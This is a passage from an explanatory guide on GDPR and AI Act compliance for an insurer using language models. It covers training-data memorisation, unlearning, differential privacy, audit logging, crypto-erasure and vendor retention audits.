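- The vendor's original training. Anthropic trained Claude on a vast amount of text, including public web pages, and one of them may mention Ms Weber. The insurer cannot change Claude, so she would have to take a request for erasure to Anthropic.
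- Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of documents. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on its claim letters, it is the controller for that training and has to deal with her request itself.

### How a model memorises text

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn a prompt into an output. Meta's open model Llama 3 has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion of them. A model processes text as tokens, which are mostly fragments of words. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, shows the name "Mia Müller" split into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model predicts each next token in a text, and software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

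Most of these adjustments teach general patterns, such as that "ller" often follows "Mü". But they can also make a particular passage very probable, especially if the training data contains many copies of it. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 50%, it will produce the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 99% per token, it will produce the passage 61% of the time. Researchers say a model has memorised a training passage if it gives the passage an unusually high probability. They use the term "extraction" for getting the model to output that passage.

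The weights have no entry for Ms Weber that an administrator could look up. Each training text slightly changes a huge number of weights, so each weight reflects a huge number of texts. The EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, accepts in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training.

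### How much do models memorise?

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models and methods, and some methods count correct guesses as memorisation. For example, a model can correctly complete "Thank you for your" without having memorised a letter that contains the phrase.

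Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much apparent memorisation could be guessing. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it was trained on and 5,000 newer ones it could not have seen. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the old passages and 1.8% of the new ones, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

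They also tested Llama 3.1 70B on books, using a later book by the same author to estimate what the model could guess. By this measure it had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorised passages were so improbable that, at a thousand attempts a second, producing one would take several times the age of the universe. They found practically no memorisation of another novel, *Killer Instinct*.

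Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing training text, but they do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four leading models of 2025. They recovered nearly all of a few books from one model, although most of their attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

Famous books appear on the web many times, whereas a local news item about Ms Weber's burst pipe might appear once. A model is therefore much less likely to have memorised the news item, though earlier research found that a single appearance can be enough. She would also struggle to find out whether a vendor had used the item. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) predicts that most modern models train on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average text was included.

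Fine-tuning is closer to the insurer's situation. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues trained models on 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich hospital to write follow-up plans. The summaries contained names, although the plans did not need them. The researchers tested whether the models would fill in those names for an attacker who already had the surrounding text.

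A small version of Llama, with 1 billion weights, got less than one name right on average after fine-tuning. In a harder test that included a hint about each name, it was right 46 times, compared with 25 times before fine-tuning. It had never seen the records before fine-tuning, so it must have guessed many names from the context. The evidence of leakage is clearer for a model with 3 billion weights. It produced names from somewhere in the records 945 times before fine-tuning and 4,803 times afterwards, although this count includes names that it attached to the wrong document. For models with 8 to 12 billion weights, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names.

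An insurer that fine-tunes a model should therefore run the same test on the original model, or it will mistake guesses for leaks. It can also repeat the test during training. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) measures, after each pass through the training data, the share of samples that the model can complete word for word.

### Does a model contain personal data?

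In July 2024 HmbBfDI concluded that language models do not store personal data. It gave three main reasons:

- Tokens such as "Mü" and "ller" say nothing about a person, and the weights record only how tokens tend to combine. An IP address or a vehicle number, by contrast, points to a particular device or car and so to its owner.
- An output that matches the training data may be a coincidence.
- Extraction takes expertise, money and access to the training data for comparison, and it may be a crime in Germany. The law counts only means of identification that are legal and do not take disproportionate effort.

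On this view, a company does not process personal data merely by storing a model on its own server. Ms Weber's rights would cover the system's inputs and outputs, but not the model's weights. The insurer could also lawfully use a model even if its developer had trained it unlawfully.

The European Data Protection Board declined to adopt such a general rule. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, or weights. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person, or obtain it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. That must hold for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use. Regulators must judge this case by case and cannot simply accept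 a developer's word. The answer may differ between a public model and one that only a company's employees can access.

A text file contains Ms Weber's data because a computer can put its letters back together, but Hamburg's first argument would imply that it doesn't, since the individual letters contain no information about her. Cooper and colleagues' comparison answers the second argument by measuring how often coincidences happen. The third is the strongest, since much of what a model has memorised would never appear in its output in practice. But how much does appear varies greatly between models and texts, which is a good reason to assess each case separately.

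In GEMA v. OpenAI, a German court has since held that text memorised inside a model can be an infringing copy, according to Ahmed and colleagues, who noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's, but it concerns copyright and does not decide what counts as personal data under the GDPR.

The insurer would find it particularly hard to show that a model fine-tuned on its own letters was anonymous. Under the EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a company that processes data on a controller's behalf has to judge whether the data is anonymous from the controller's perspective. A cloud provider hosting the fine-tuned model would therefore have to judge whether the insurer could identify people from it, and the insurer has the original letters for comparison.

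### What must a company check before using someone else's model?

Under Opinion 28/2024, a company that deploys another developer's model should make an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it. The Board's examples of what to consider include the source of the data, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more detailed if using the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data.

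The insurer cannot inspect Claude's training data, so in practice it has to ask Anthropic what sources it used and what it did to limit memorisation. It should also search for decisions against Anthropic and put the results in its risk assessment. Providers of AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk have to declare that those systems comply with data protection law. Regulators may take that declaration into account, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

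If the developer did break the law, the insurer does not automatically have to stop using the model. An insurer that relies on legitimate interests has to consider the infringement when weighing those interests against the rights of the people concerned. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier infringement should not affect its use. However, a regulator can order the developer to retrain a model or, where proportionate, erase it, so an insurer that has built its claims process around one model should know how it would switch to another.

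### The complaints about ChatGPT and the Italian fine

A model can also produce false statements about a person that were never in its training data. The campaign group noyb filed a complaint in Austria in 2024 because ChatGPT got someone's date of birth wrong. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts.

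On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. The complaint relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Dawn (2025) reported that ChatGPT had stopped repeating the claim because it now searched the web before answering, but noyb said the false information remained in the system. Noyb's statement is difficult to verify because the model may have put the story together from general patterns instead of repeating a stored sentence. For the same reason, deleting one training document might not stop the model from producing the story again.

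The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, went further than any other. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) reports that a Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which made the Irish authority its lead regulator from February 2024, so the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case.

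The court's full reasoning, published in May, shows that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. Whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully is now a question for the Irish authority, at least in principle. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, said instead that the court had overturned the substance of the Garante's decision. The paper also described the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe, which implies that neither noyb complaint had led to one by then.

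These cases give the insurer no final European finding against OpenAI to weigh in its assessment, but they do not clear OpenAI either. They also suggest that the insurer should instruct the claims tool's model to answer questions about customers only from the retrieved letters, and should check that it does so. Otherwise, the model might fill a gap in Ms Weber's file with a guess.

### Retraining and output filters

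The surest remedy is retraining. The insurer removes Ms Weber's letters from the training set, returns to a version of the model that was not trained on them, and trains again. It must also delete the version that was trained on the letters, along with its backups. For a frontier model, this would mean repeating a very expensive training run, which no vendor is likely to do for one person. Fine-tuning is much cheaper to repeat, particularly with the method that Szep and colleagues used, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The insurer could delete those additional weights and train new ones without the letters.

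An output filter is software that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks some of them, for example any that contain Ms Weber's name. The insurer can add such a rule in minutes, but the filter may also block correct answers about other people called Weber, and miss a misspelling or a description that identifies her without her name. The list of names to block is itself personal data. The filter leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without it.

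In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB treats filters as the immediate response when a model trained on scraped data reveals sensitive information, and says developers should also consider unlearning in the longer term. It adds that unlearning may become an alternative to filters and retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion.

### Unlearning and how to test it

Approximate unlearning tries to change an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain texts. Suppose θ stands for the weights, L_forget(θ) for the model's prediction error on Ms Weber's letters, and L_retain(θ) for its error on the material it should still know. A simple method looks for the weights that minimise

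L_retain(θ) − λ L_forget(θ)

where λ sets how strongly to favour forgetting. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting her letters badly. Since that error can grow without limit, the method can damage the rest of the model. UnDial, the method that Szep and colleagues tested, instead lowers the probability of the tokens to be forgotten and trains the model to match the adjusted probabilities.

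The ideal test compares the altered model with one retrained without her letters. Both should give the letters about the same probability. A much lower probability from the altered model would also be suspicious, because it would show that somebody had tried to remove them. Retraining a large model usually costs too much, so researchers rely on substitutes. They check whether the model still produces the text, using measures described in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), such as exact matches and the longest overlap. They also check whether the model has become worse at other tasks, and whether the forgotten text returns after further changes to the model.

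Unlearned information often returns. At the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang of Pennsylvania State University and colleagues reported testing unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models still had 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. This rose to 83% when the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. These methods change the weights so little that rounding can reverse the change. An insurer that used one to remove Ms Weber's letters could unintentionally restore them by later compressing the model.

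### What differential privacy guarantees

Differentially private training limits in advance how much any one record can affect the model. At each step, the software caps the influence of each record and adds random noise to the adjustment. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

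Adding one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 2, the factor is e², about 7.4. Let D contain Ms Weber's letter about her son, let D′ be the same data without it, and let S be the set of models that answer "asthma" when asked about his health. Asthma is common, so suppose that training without the letter produces such a model 1% of the time. Training with the letter can then produce one at most about 7.4% of the time, plus δ, which Szep and colleagues set at 0.001%.

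The guarantee weakens quickly as ε rises. At ε = 6 the factor is about 403, so the formula would allow the 1% to rise almost to certainty. The guarantee also covers only one record, and Ms Weber wrote four letters. If each letter counts as a separate record, the factor for all four at ε = 2 is e⁸, or nearly 3,000. To protect her as a person, the insurer would have to treat all of a customer's letters as a single record. Szep and colleagues could not test this kind of protection because their data did not group the records by patient.

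The table shows their results for the discharge summaries. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans matched the real ones, with a maximum of 1. The name counts come from the test with hints. Preference training shows the model pairs of texts and teaches it to prefer the one with the names masked.

| | Task score, 1 billion weights | Correct names | Task score, 8 billion weights | Correct names |
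|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.52 | 25 | 0.40 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 46 | 0.74 | 48 |
| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 27 | 0.72 | 50 |
| Unlearning (UnDial) | 0.70 | 29 | 0.64 | 51 |
| Preference training | 0.72 | 31 | 0.70 | 3 |

The smaller model's figures after fine-tuning are averages over several runs, and the rest come from single runs. Differential privacy returned the smaller model's count almost to that of a model never trained on the records, with little loss in task performance. It did not change the larger model's count. Preference training reduced the larger model's count to 3, far below what the model could guess before fine-tuning, so it probably taught the model to withhold names rather than forget them. The unlearning row does not show how well UnDial removes the names it targets, because the researchers applied it to different names from those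 they tested.

Differential privacy reduces a model's performance more when the dataset is small, because there are fewer other records to mask each one. With only 2,553 pathology reports, it cut the information-extraction score from 0.86 to 0.55, while unlearning cut it to 0.72. It also reduces the performance of models trained from scratch. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained at ε = 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but rated the model's abilities as similar to those of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

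### Why retrieval is easier to correct and erase

Suppose Ms Weber moves house and asks the insurer to correct her address. With retrieval, the insurer changes the row in its source table, and the claims tool uses the new address once the search index has updated. A model fine-tuned on her old address might keep producing it. Further training on the new address would make that address more probable but wouldn't reliably remove the old one, so the insurer would have to retrain from a version of the model trained on neither address.

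Erasure and access raise the same difficulty. The insurer can search an index for her letters, delete them and confirm that they are gone, but it cannot list what the weights contain about her. A fine-tuned model might reveal personal data on the next question even if a hundred test questions produced none. It also cannot check a handler's permissions before drawing on what it has memorised, as a retrieval system can before fetching a letter, so anyone allowed to use the model might obtain data from any file in the training set.

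Fine-tuning can still be useful to teach a model the insurer's style or the layout of its forms, which does not require real customers' data. HmbBfDI recommends using as little personal data as possible and preferring synthetic data where suitable. If the insurer does train on real letters, it should record which letters went into each version and keep the original model, so that it can retrain without Ms Weber's letters. It would have to retrain whenever a customer had a valid claim to erasure.

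## What must be logged, and who can audit it?

The insurer needs records of both its everyday use of the claims tool and any training, to support two kinds of audit. In an internal audit, the insurer examines what its own staff and software did with a model, such as whether a handler looked up a neighbour's claim. In a vendor audit, it checks whether Snowflake, AWS or Anthropic kept their promises. The insurer can use its own logs for an internal audit, but a vendor audit depends mostly on evidence that the vendors supply.

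### Which laws require a log?

The GDPR requires the controller to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles, a duty known as accountability. It must also keep a written register of its processing activities. Neither duty explicitly requires a log of individual prompts, but if a regulator asks who has seen the information about Ms Weber's son's asthma, an insurer without such a log will have trouble answering.

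The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so it covers a model that sets health insurance premiums. It probably doesn't cover a tool that summarises letters about a burst pipe for a human handler.

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these events must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For other systems, it does not specify whether a log must contain the prompt. Two technical standards, one international and one European, should give more detail. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, provides requirements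 for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Smith (2026) wrote in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither standard was final.

Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts its name on it, while a deployer uses it. An insurer that builds a pricing tool on Claude for its own use can be both. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions, including insurers, keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

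These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, one reason for the delay is that technical standards arrived late. The regulation is already law, unlike the proposed changes to the GDPR.

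The regulation also exempts most systems already in use on the start date, until their design changes significantly. An insurer that introduces its pricing tool in November 2027 might therefore not have to keep logs under the Act for years. It is less clear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, and vendors release new models several times a year.

The EU's AI Office directly supervises some AI systems, such as a chatbot made by the developer of the underlying model. For these systems, it can order a company to keep all the data needed to assess compliance, and it can appoint outside auditors. A retention order could suspend a company's deletion policy, as the New York court's order did at OpenAI.

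### Rules for finance and health

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its detailed rules require these firms to log events such as access and changes to IT systems, and to protect the logs against tampering and deletion. DORA does not mention prompts, but these rules also apply to a claims tool built on a language model, because it is an IT system.

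In the United States, broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients, must keep their business communications for three years, and investment advisers must keep theirs for five, according to *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025) from SIFMA, the industry's lobby group. Regulators have not decided whether a prompt is a communication. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) explains that internal messages count as records but internet searches traditionally do not, and a prompt resembles both.

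FINRA, which oversees American broker-dealers, suggests in its guidance *GenAI* that firms store prompt and output logs and track which model version they used and when. Archive Intel, which sells archiving software and would profit from a stricter reading, points out that this is one sentence in a list of practices that firms "may want to consider", though some commentators present it as a new duty. Duane Morris reports that firms are nevertheless moving towards keeping the logs. The law firm Shumaker advises treating them as records if a firm uses them in supervision, recommendations or dealings with customers.

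The rules may change. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the Securities and Exchange Commission had two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October. One would clarify or remove "business as such", the vague phrase that determines which communications a broker-dealer must keep.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires American hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health data, but *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))* notes that the rule does not specify which events to log. Companies often quote six years as the retention period for HIPAA logs. That figure comes from a different clause, available in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The clause covers written policies and any action or assessment that the rule requires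 an organisation to document, and it is debatable whether every log entry qualifies. A stricter Security Rule was proposed in January 2025 but is not yet final. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the projected date was previously May 2026.

None of these rules requires every company to keep every prompt. In most cases the insurer must decide how much to record, and must justify that decision under the GDPR.

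### What a useful entry contains

An entry for the question about the burst pipe might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and user | 1 December 2026, 10:14; a named handler in property claims | Who asked |
| Purpose | Ms Weber's claim number | Whether the handler had a reason to look |
| Documents retrieved | Reference and version numbers of four letters | What the model received, and whether it included another customer's data |
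| Instructions | Version 12 of the tool's standing instructions | Whether a change in wording caused an error |
| Model and route | Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock, Frankfurt, `aws_review` | Which companies handled the data and who may have kept a copy |
| Tools called | One query of the payments table, with the result | What an agent did, beyond what it wrote |
| Output | The summary | What the handler read |
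| Human action | Handler corrected one sentence and saved the summary | Whether a person checked it |

Software can fill in most of these fields automatically, but not the reason for the handler's question. The insurer can set the tool to reject questions entered without a claim number. The claim number also helps the insurer answer Ms Weber. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that a customer can learn when and why employees consulted her data, but is not normally entitled to the employees' names.

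The version numbers matter because the insurer may later correct a letter in its source table. A reference number alone would then lead the auditor to text that was not in the prompt. Recording references instead of full passages avoids making another copy of the letters, but the auditor can then reconstruct the prompt only while the insurer still has the right versions. A cautious design is to store the full text for a few months and the references for longer.

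For AI agents, the insurer also needs to record who started each task, because an agent often logs in through a service account and the entry would otherwise identify only the software. For agents that can act or make transactions, Shumaker reads FINRA's report as recommending an audit trail of actions and explicit human checkpoints before execution. The log should therefore also show who approved a payment and what information that person was shown.

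A field marked "reviewed" is weak evidence of human oversight. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, says companies often point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It wants a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. aai-institute recommends logging users' changes as well as inputs and outputs. A log with no changes across 5,000 summaries would be a sign that handlers are not checking them, unless every summary was perfect.

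### What the products record

Snowflake spreads its records of AI use over several tables. One lists calls to its AI functions, with the tables and columns they used. Another lists the user, the time and the database query its data-analysis tool generated. The full inputs and outputs of its AI agents are in the event table described earlier.

Reading that table, seeing its full text and deleting its entries each require a separate permission, and Snowflake grants none by default. The insurer can therefore let its IT team check response times in the metadata without showing them Ms Weber's letters. It should also avoid letting one person both see the full text and delete entries, because an investigator with both permissions could remove evidence of their own searches.

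Databricks' AI Gateway records who used which model and how much. It can also log the full text of requests and responses to a table in the customer's account, but an administrator has to turn this on. The insurer should test the full-text log with its longest prompts, because Databricks has limited the size of the text it records.

The vendors' compliance interfaces mainly cover the chat apps employees use. OpenAI's lets a ChatGPT Enterprise customer export conversations and files to archiving or security software, and Anthropic's Compliance API does the same for Claude. Microsoft's audit log shows who used Copilot, when, and which files Copilot opened, but the text of the conversation is stored with the user's mailbox, and investigators use a separate tool to search it. The claims tool calls a model through an API, so the insurer or its platform has to write the log.

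An automatic log can also be wrong. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Microsoft's audit log might not record that the file had been used. Until Microsoft fixed the fault in August, a departing employee could have read a confidential file this way, and anyone searching the log would have found no record of it. The insurer should test its own logs by asking the model questions with known answers and checking that the right documents appear in the log.

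### Logs also monitor employees

A log that can show whether a claims handler looked up a neighbour also shows when she started work, how many claims she closed and the questions she did not want to ask a colleague. The log is personal data about her, and she can ask for a copy. In Germany, a works council has a say in introducing any technical system that can be used to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The insurer therefore needs the council's agreement before turning on a full-text log, even if it plans to use the log only to investigate security incidents.

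The insurer should set out what managers may use the log for. Searching it after a complaint about snooping is easy to justify, but ranking handlers by their prompts is a new purpose. If the insurer used an AI system to evaluate handlers from their logs, that system would probably be high-risk, because Annex III includes monitoring and evaluating workers. The insurer would then have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using the system, and eventually keep the system's own logs as well.

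### Can a log be permanent and still allow erasure?

Ms Weber asked for erasure on 11 January 2027, six weeks after the handler's question. Her request to delete part of the log conflicts with an auditor's need for a log that nobody can change, and the law does not fully resolve the conflict. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs of high-risk systems applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that EU law requires a company to keep. The claims tool probably isn't high-risk, so the insurer would more likely argue that it needs the entry for its security or for legal claims. That argument is strong for keeping a record that a handler opened her file, but much weaker for keeping a full copy of a letter about her son.

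A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing one comma changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the log's entries, the software calculates a fingerprint for each entry from its contents and the fingerprint before it:

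hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Suppose an administrator changes entry 500 to hide a search for a neighbour. The fingerprint of entry 500 no longer matches, so the administrator has to recalculate it and every later fingerprint, because each one depends on the one before. Someone who controls the whole log can do this in seconds, so the insurer has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to somebody outside that person's control, such as its auditor. If it does so every hour, the administrator can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection. AWS offers a similar chain of hourly fingerprints for CloudTrail, its log of actions in a customer's account.

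The chain does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. It also complicates erasure, because if the insurer deletes Ms Weber's entry, an auditor can no longer check its fingerprint or tell lawful erasure from a cover-up.

Encryption can solve most of this problem if the insurer uses a separate key for each customer:

1. When Ms Weber first appears in the log, the software creates a random key for her and stores it away from the log.
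2. It encrypts the prompt and output with her key.
3. It writes an entry containing the encrypted text, the time, the handler, the model version and a random number that stands for Ms Weber.
4. It calculates the fingerprint from the entry in its encrypted form.

The insurer destroys the key to erase her data. The encrypted text stays in the log unchanged, so every fingerprint still matches, but nobody can read the text. An auditor can still see that a particular handler used Claude at 10:14 on 1 December.

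Several things remain after the insurer has destroyed the key:

- The unencrypted fields. The random number still identifies Ms Weber as long as the insurer has a list linking it to her name. The insurer has to delete her row from that list, and a claim number in the purpose field would identify her as well.
- Backups of the key. One forgotten copy makes all her entries readable again. But an insurer that keeps no backups could lose the whole log in a hardware failure.
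- Text that has already left the log. Security software may hold a decrypted copy, and so may an auditor who took a sample.
- Fingerprints of readable text. If the software had fingerprinted the word "asthma" before encrypting it, anyone could hash a list of illnesses and find the match. The fourth step avoids this by using the encrypted form.
- Other people's data. A prompt can contain letters from two customers, so the software should encrypt each passage with the key of the customer whose file it came from. An output that compares their claims is harder to divide. If either key can open it, destroying one key erases nothing. If opening it takes both keys, erasing Ms Weber's data also erases the other customer's record.

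Her son's case raises the same problem, because his illness is mentioned in a letter encrypted with her key. The legal effect of destroying a key is also uncertain. France's data protection authority wrote in 2018, about blockchains, that destroying keys comes close to erasure, but left open whether the two are equivalent. Even after the key is destroyed, anyone who breaks the cipher could read the encrypted text.

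Common products don't work this way. Snowflake can encrypt saved conversations with a key that the insurer manages, but revoking that key would affect every customer's conversations, not just Ms Weber's. Many companies would find it simpler to delete the text of all prompts after a fixed period, such as 90 days, and keep a chained log of bare events for longer. The insurer should check for pending disputes before it destroys a key, because Ms Weber's log entry might be the only evidence that the handler saw her invoice, and either side might need it.

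### What a vendor's certificates test

For a vendor audit, the insurer usually starts with reports that the vendor has already commissioned. There are three common ones:

- **SOC 2** is a report by an independent accounting firm on a company's controls. A Type 1 report assesses their design on one date. A Type 2 report also tests samples to see whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Security is compulsory, but the company chooses whether to include confidentiality and privacy.
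- **ISO 27001** certifies that a company has a system for managing information security, with risk assessments, responsibilities and internal checks. Auditors return every year and renew the certificate every three years.
- **ISO 42001**, published in 2023, does the same for the management of AI. It covers matters such as policies and impact assessments, and does not certify that a particular model is safe or that a vendor deletes prompts.

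A SOC 2 Type 2 report can include a useful test of deletion only if the audited company's description lists deletion of prompts as a control. The insurer should read that description, the exceptions the auditor found, and the section on other suppliers. Companies often leave their suppliers out, so Snowflake's report may exclude the AWS service that runs Claude. AWS introduced a retention setting in June, so a report for the year ending that month could cover the setting for a few weeks at most.

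The GDPR gives the insurer its own right to audit processors. Under the vendors' agreements, this usually means reading those same reports, with at most one visit a year. A visit to a data centre would show the insurer only the hardware and physical security. It would learn more about whether its data is deleted by sending a prompt with a unique phrase, waiting 31 days and asking the vendor's engineers to search for the phrase while an auditor watches. This test would still miss copies in any store the engineers didn't know about or didn't mention.

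Financial firms have stronger audit rights. If the claims tool supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to give the insurer, its auditors and its supervisor extensive rights to inspect the supplier. Several firms can share one audit. EU supervisors can also inspect suppliers they designate as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, in November 2025, included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

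In the United States, Rule 17a-4(i) requires companies that store a broker-dealer's records to file a formal undertaking about them. SIFMA reports that some cloud providers refuse, so the arrangement can fail before an audit starts. It wants the SEC to drop the requirement, which it says discourages firms from using secure modern technology. But dropping it would remove a commitment that regulators can use to obtain records held by another company.

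### Retention claims that outsiders cannot check

A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) can check only a small part of OpenAI's promise to keep no prompts or responses. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats the "store" option in its main API functions as false, even if the request sets it to true. The customer can send such a request and then try to retrieve the response. If the retrieval fails, the customer knows that its software cannot reach a stored copy, but OpenAI may still have one.

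The same limit applies to the other promises that matter most to buyers. The insurer cannot confirm from outside that a server never wrote a prompt to disk, that stored classifier results contain no customer text, or that nobody trained a model on customer text. It can ask for the log of staff access, but that log shows only access through the route the vendor records. An auditor with access to the vendor's code and storage could check much more, though only for the software running at the time of the audit. Contractual penalties and the risk of a whistleblower give vendors good reasons to keep their word, but they are not evidence that a vendor deleted the data.

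### Does zero retention move the burden of evidence?

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS that zero data retention shifts the work of investigating incidents to the customer. In the same article, Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner said she expects zero data retention to make AI easier to adopt in finance and healthcare, depending on how companies implement it and what regulators advise.

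Gogia is right about investigations, but less has changed than the argument implies. The GDPR already required the insurer to demonstrate its own compliance. A vendor's 30-day log was never much help with that, because it was designed to catch misuse, the insurer could not search it freely, and it would usually have been deleted before a regulator's letter arrived.

Zero data retention (ZDR) can remove evidence the insurer needs when requests bypass its own systems. Suppose a thief steals the key that the claims tool uses to call a model and sends requests from another computer. The insurer's log has no record of them. With ordinary retention, the vendor might have the text and could help establish which letters the thief submitted. Under ZDR, the vendor may have only account and usage data, such as the time and volume of requests.

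The insurer can reduce that risk by sending all requests through one gateway that it controls, keeping the key there, and having the vendor reject calls from any other network address. Duane Morris similarly advises broker-dealers that it is safer to route business use through approved platforms that keep logs. The gateway's log becomes the best record of what the insurer did with the model, and also the largest collection of its customers' letters outside the claims system.

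## How much can be hidden from the model vendor?

Contracts and retention settings govern what a vendor or cloud provider may do with Ms Weber's letters, but the text is still readable on the machines that run the model. To limit that, the insurer can have the gateway that logs its prompts replace names and numbers before they leave, have the model run in isolated hardware, have it compute on encrypted text, or run its own copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

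Some familiar protections don't stop the vendor from seeing sensitive text. Customer-managed keys protect stored copies, but not text that a model is processing. Snowflake's column masking hides a name in a table column but not in the body of a letter. Differential privacy limits what a trained model reveals, not what a vendor receives.

### Replacing names and numbers

Redaction removes identifying details for good. Pseudonymisation replaces them with codes that the company can reverse, which suits a claims tool better because the handler needs the names back:

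1. A detector on the insurer's server finds "Ms Weber", her address and her policy number in the retrieved passages.
2. The software replaces them with `PERSON_1`, `ADDRESS_1` and `ACCOUNT_1`, and keeps the list of pairs on the insurer's server.
3. The model answers that `PERSON_1` enclosed the plumber's invoice with the third letter.
4. The software puts the original values back, and the handler reads an ordinary sentence.

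Numbers are easier to detect than names. A bank account number in the international IBAN format contains two check digits, so a simple rule can confirm a match. Names have no fixed form, so current tools use a small language model that classifies each word using the words around it.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, works this way. According to the model card by OpenAI (2026), it has 1.5 billion weights, uses 50 million of them for each token, and can run on a laptop or in a web browser. The licence allows commercial use. The filter labels all the tokens in a text in one pass, and a second step joins the labels into complete names or addresses. It looks for eight kinds of detail: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It does not look for illnesses, so the mention of asthma would stay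 in the prompt.

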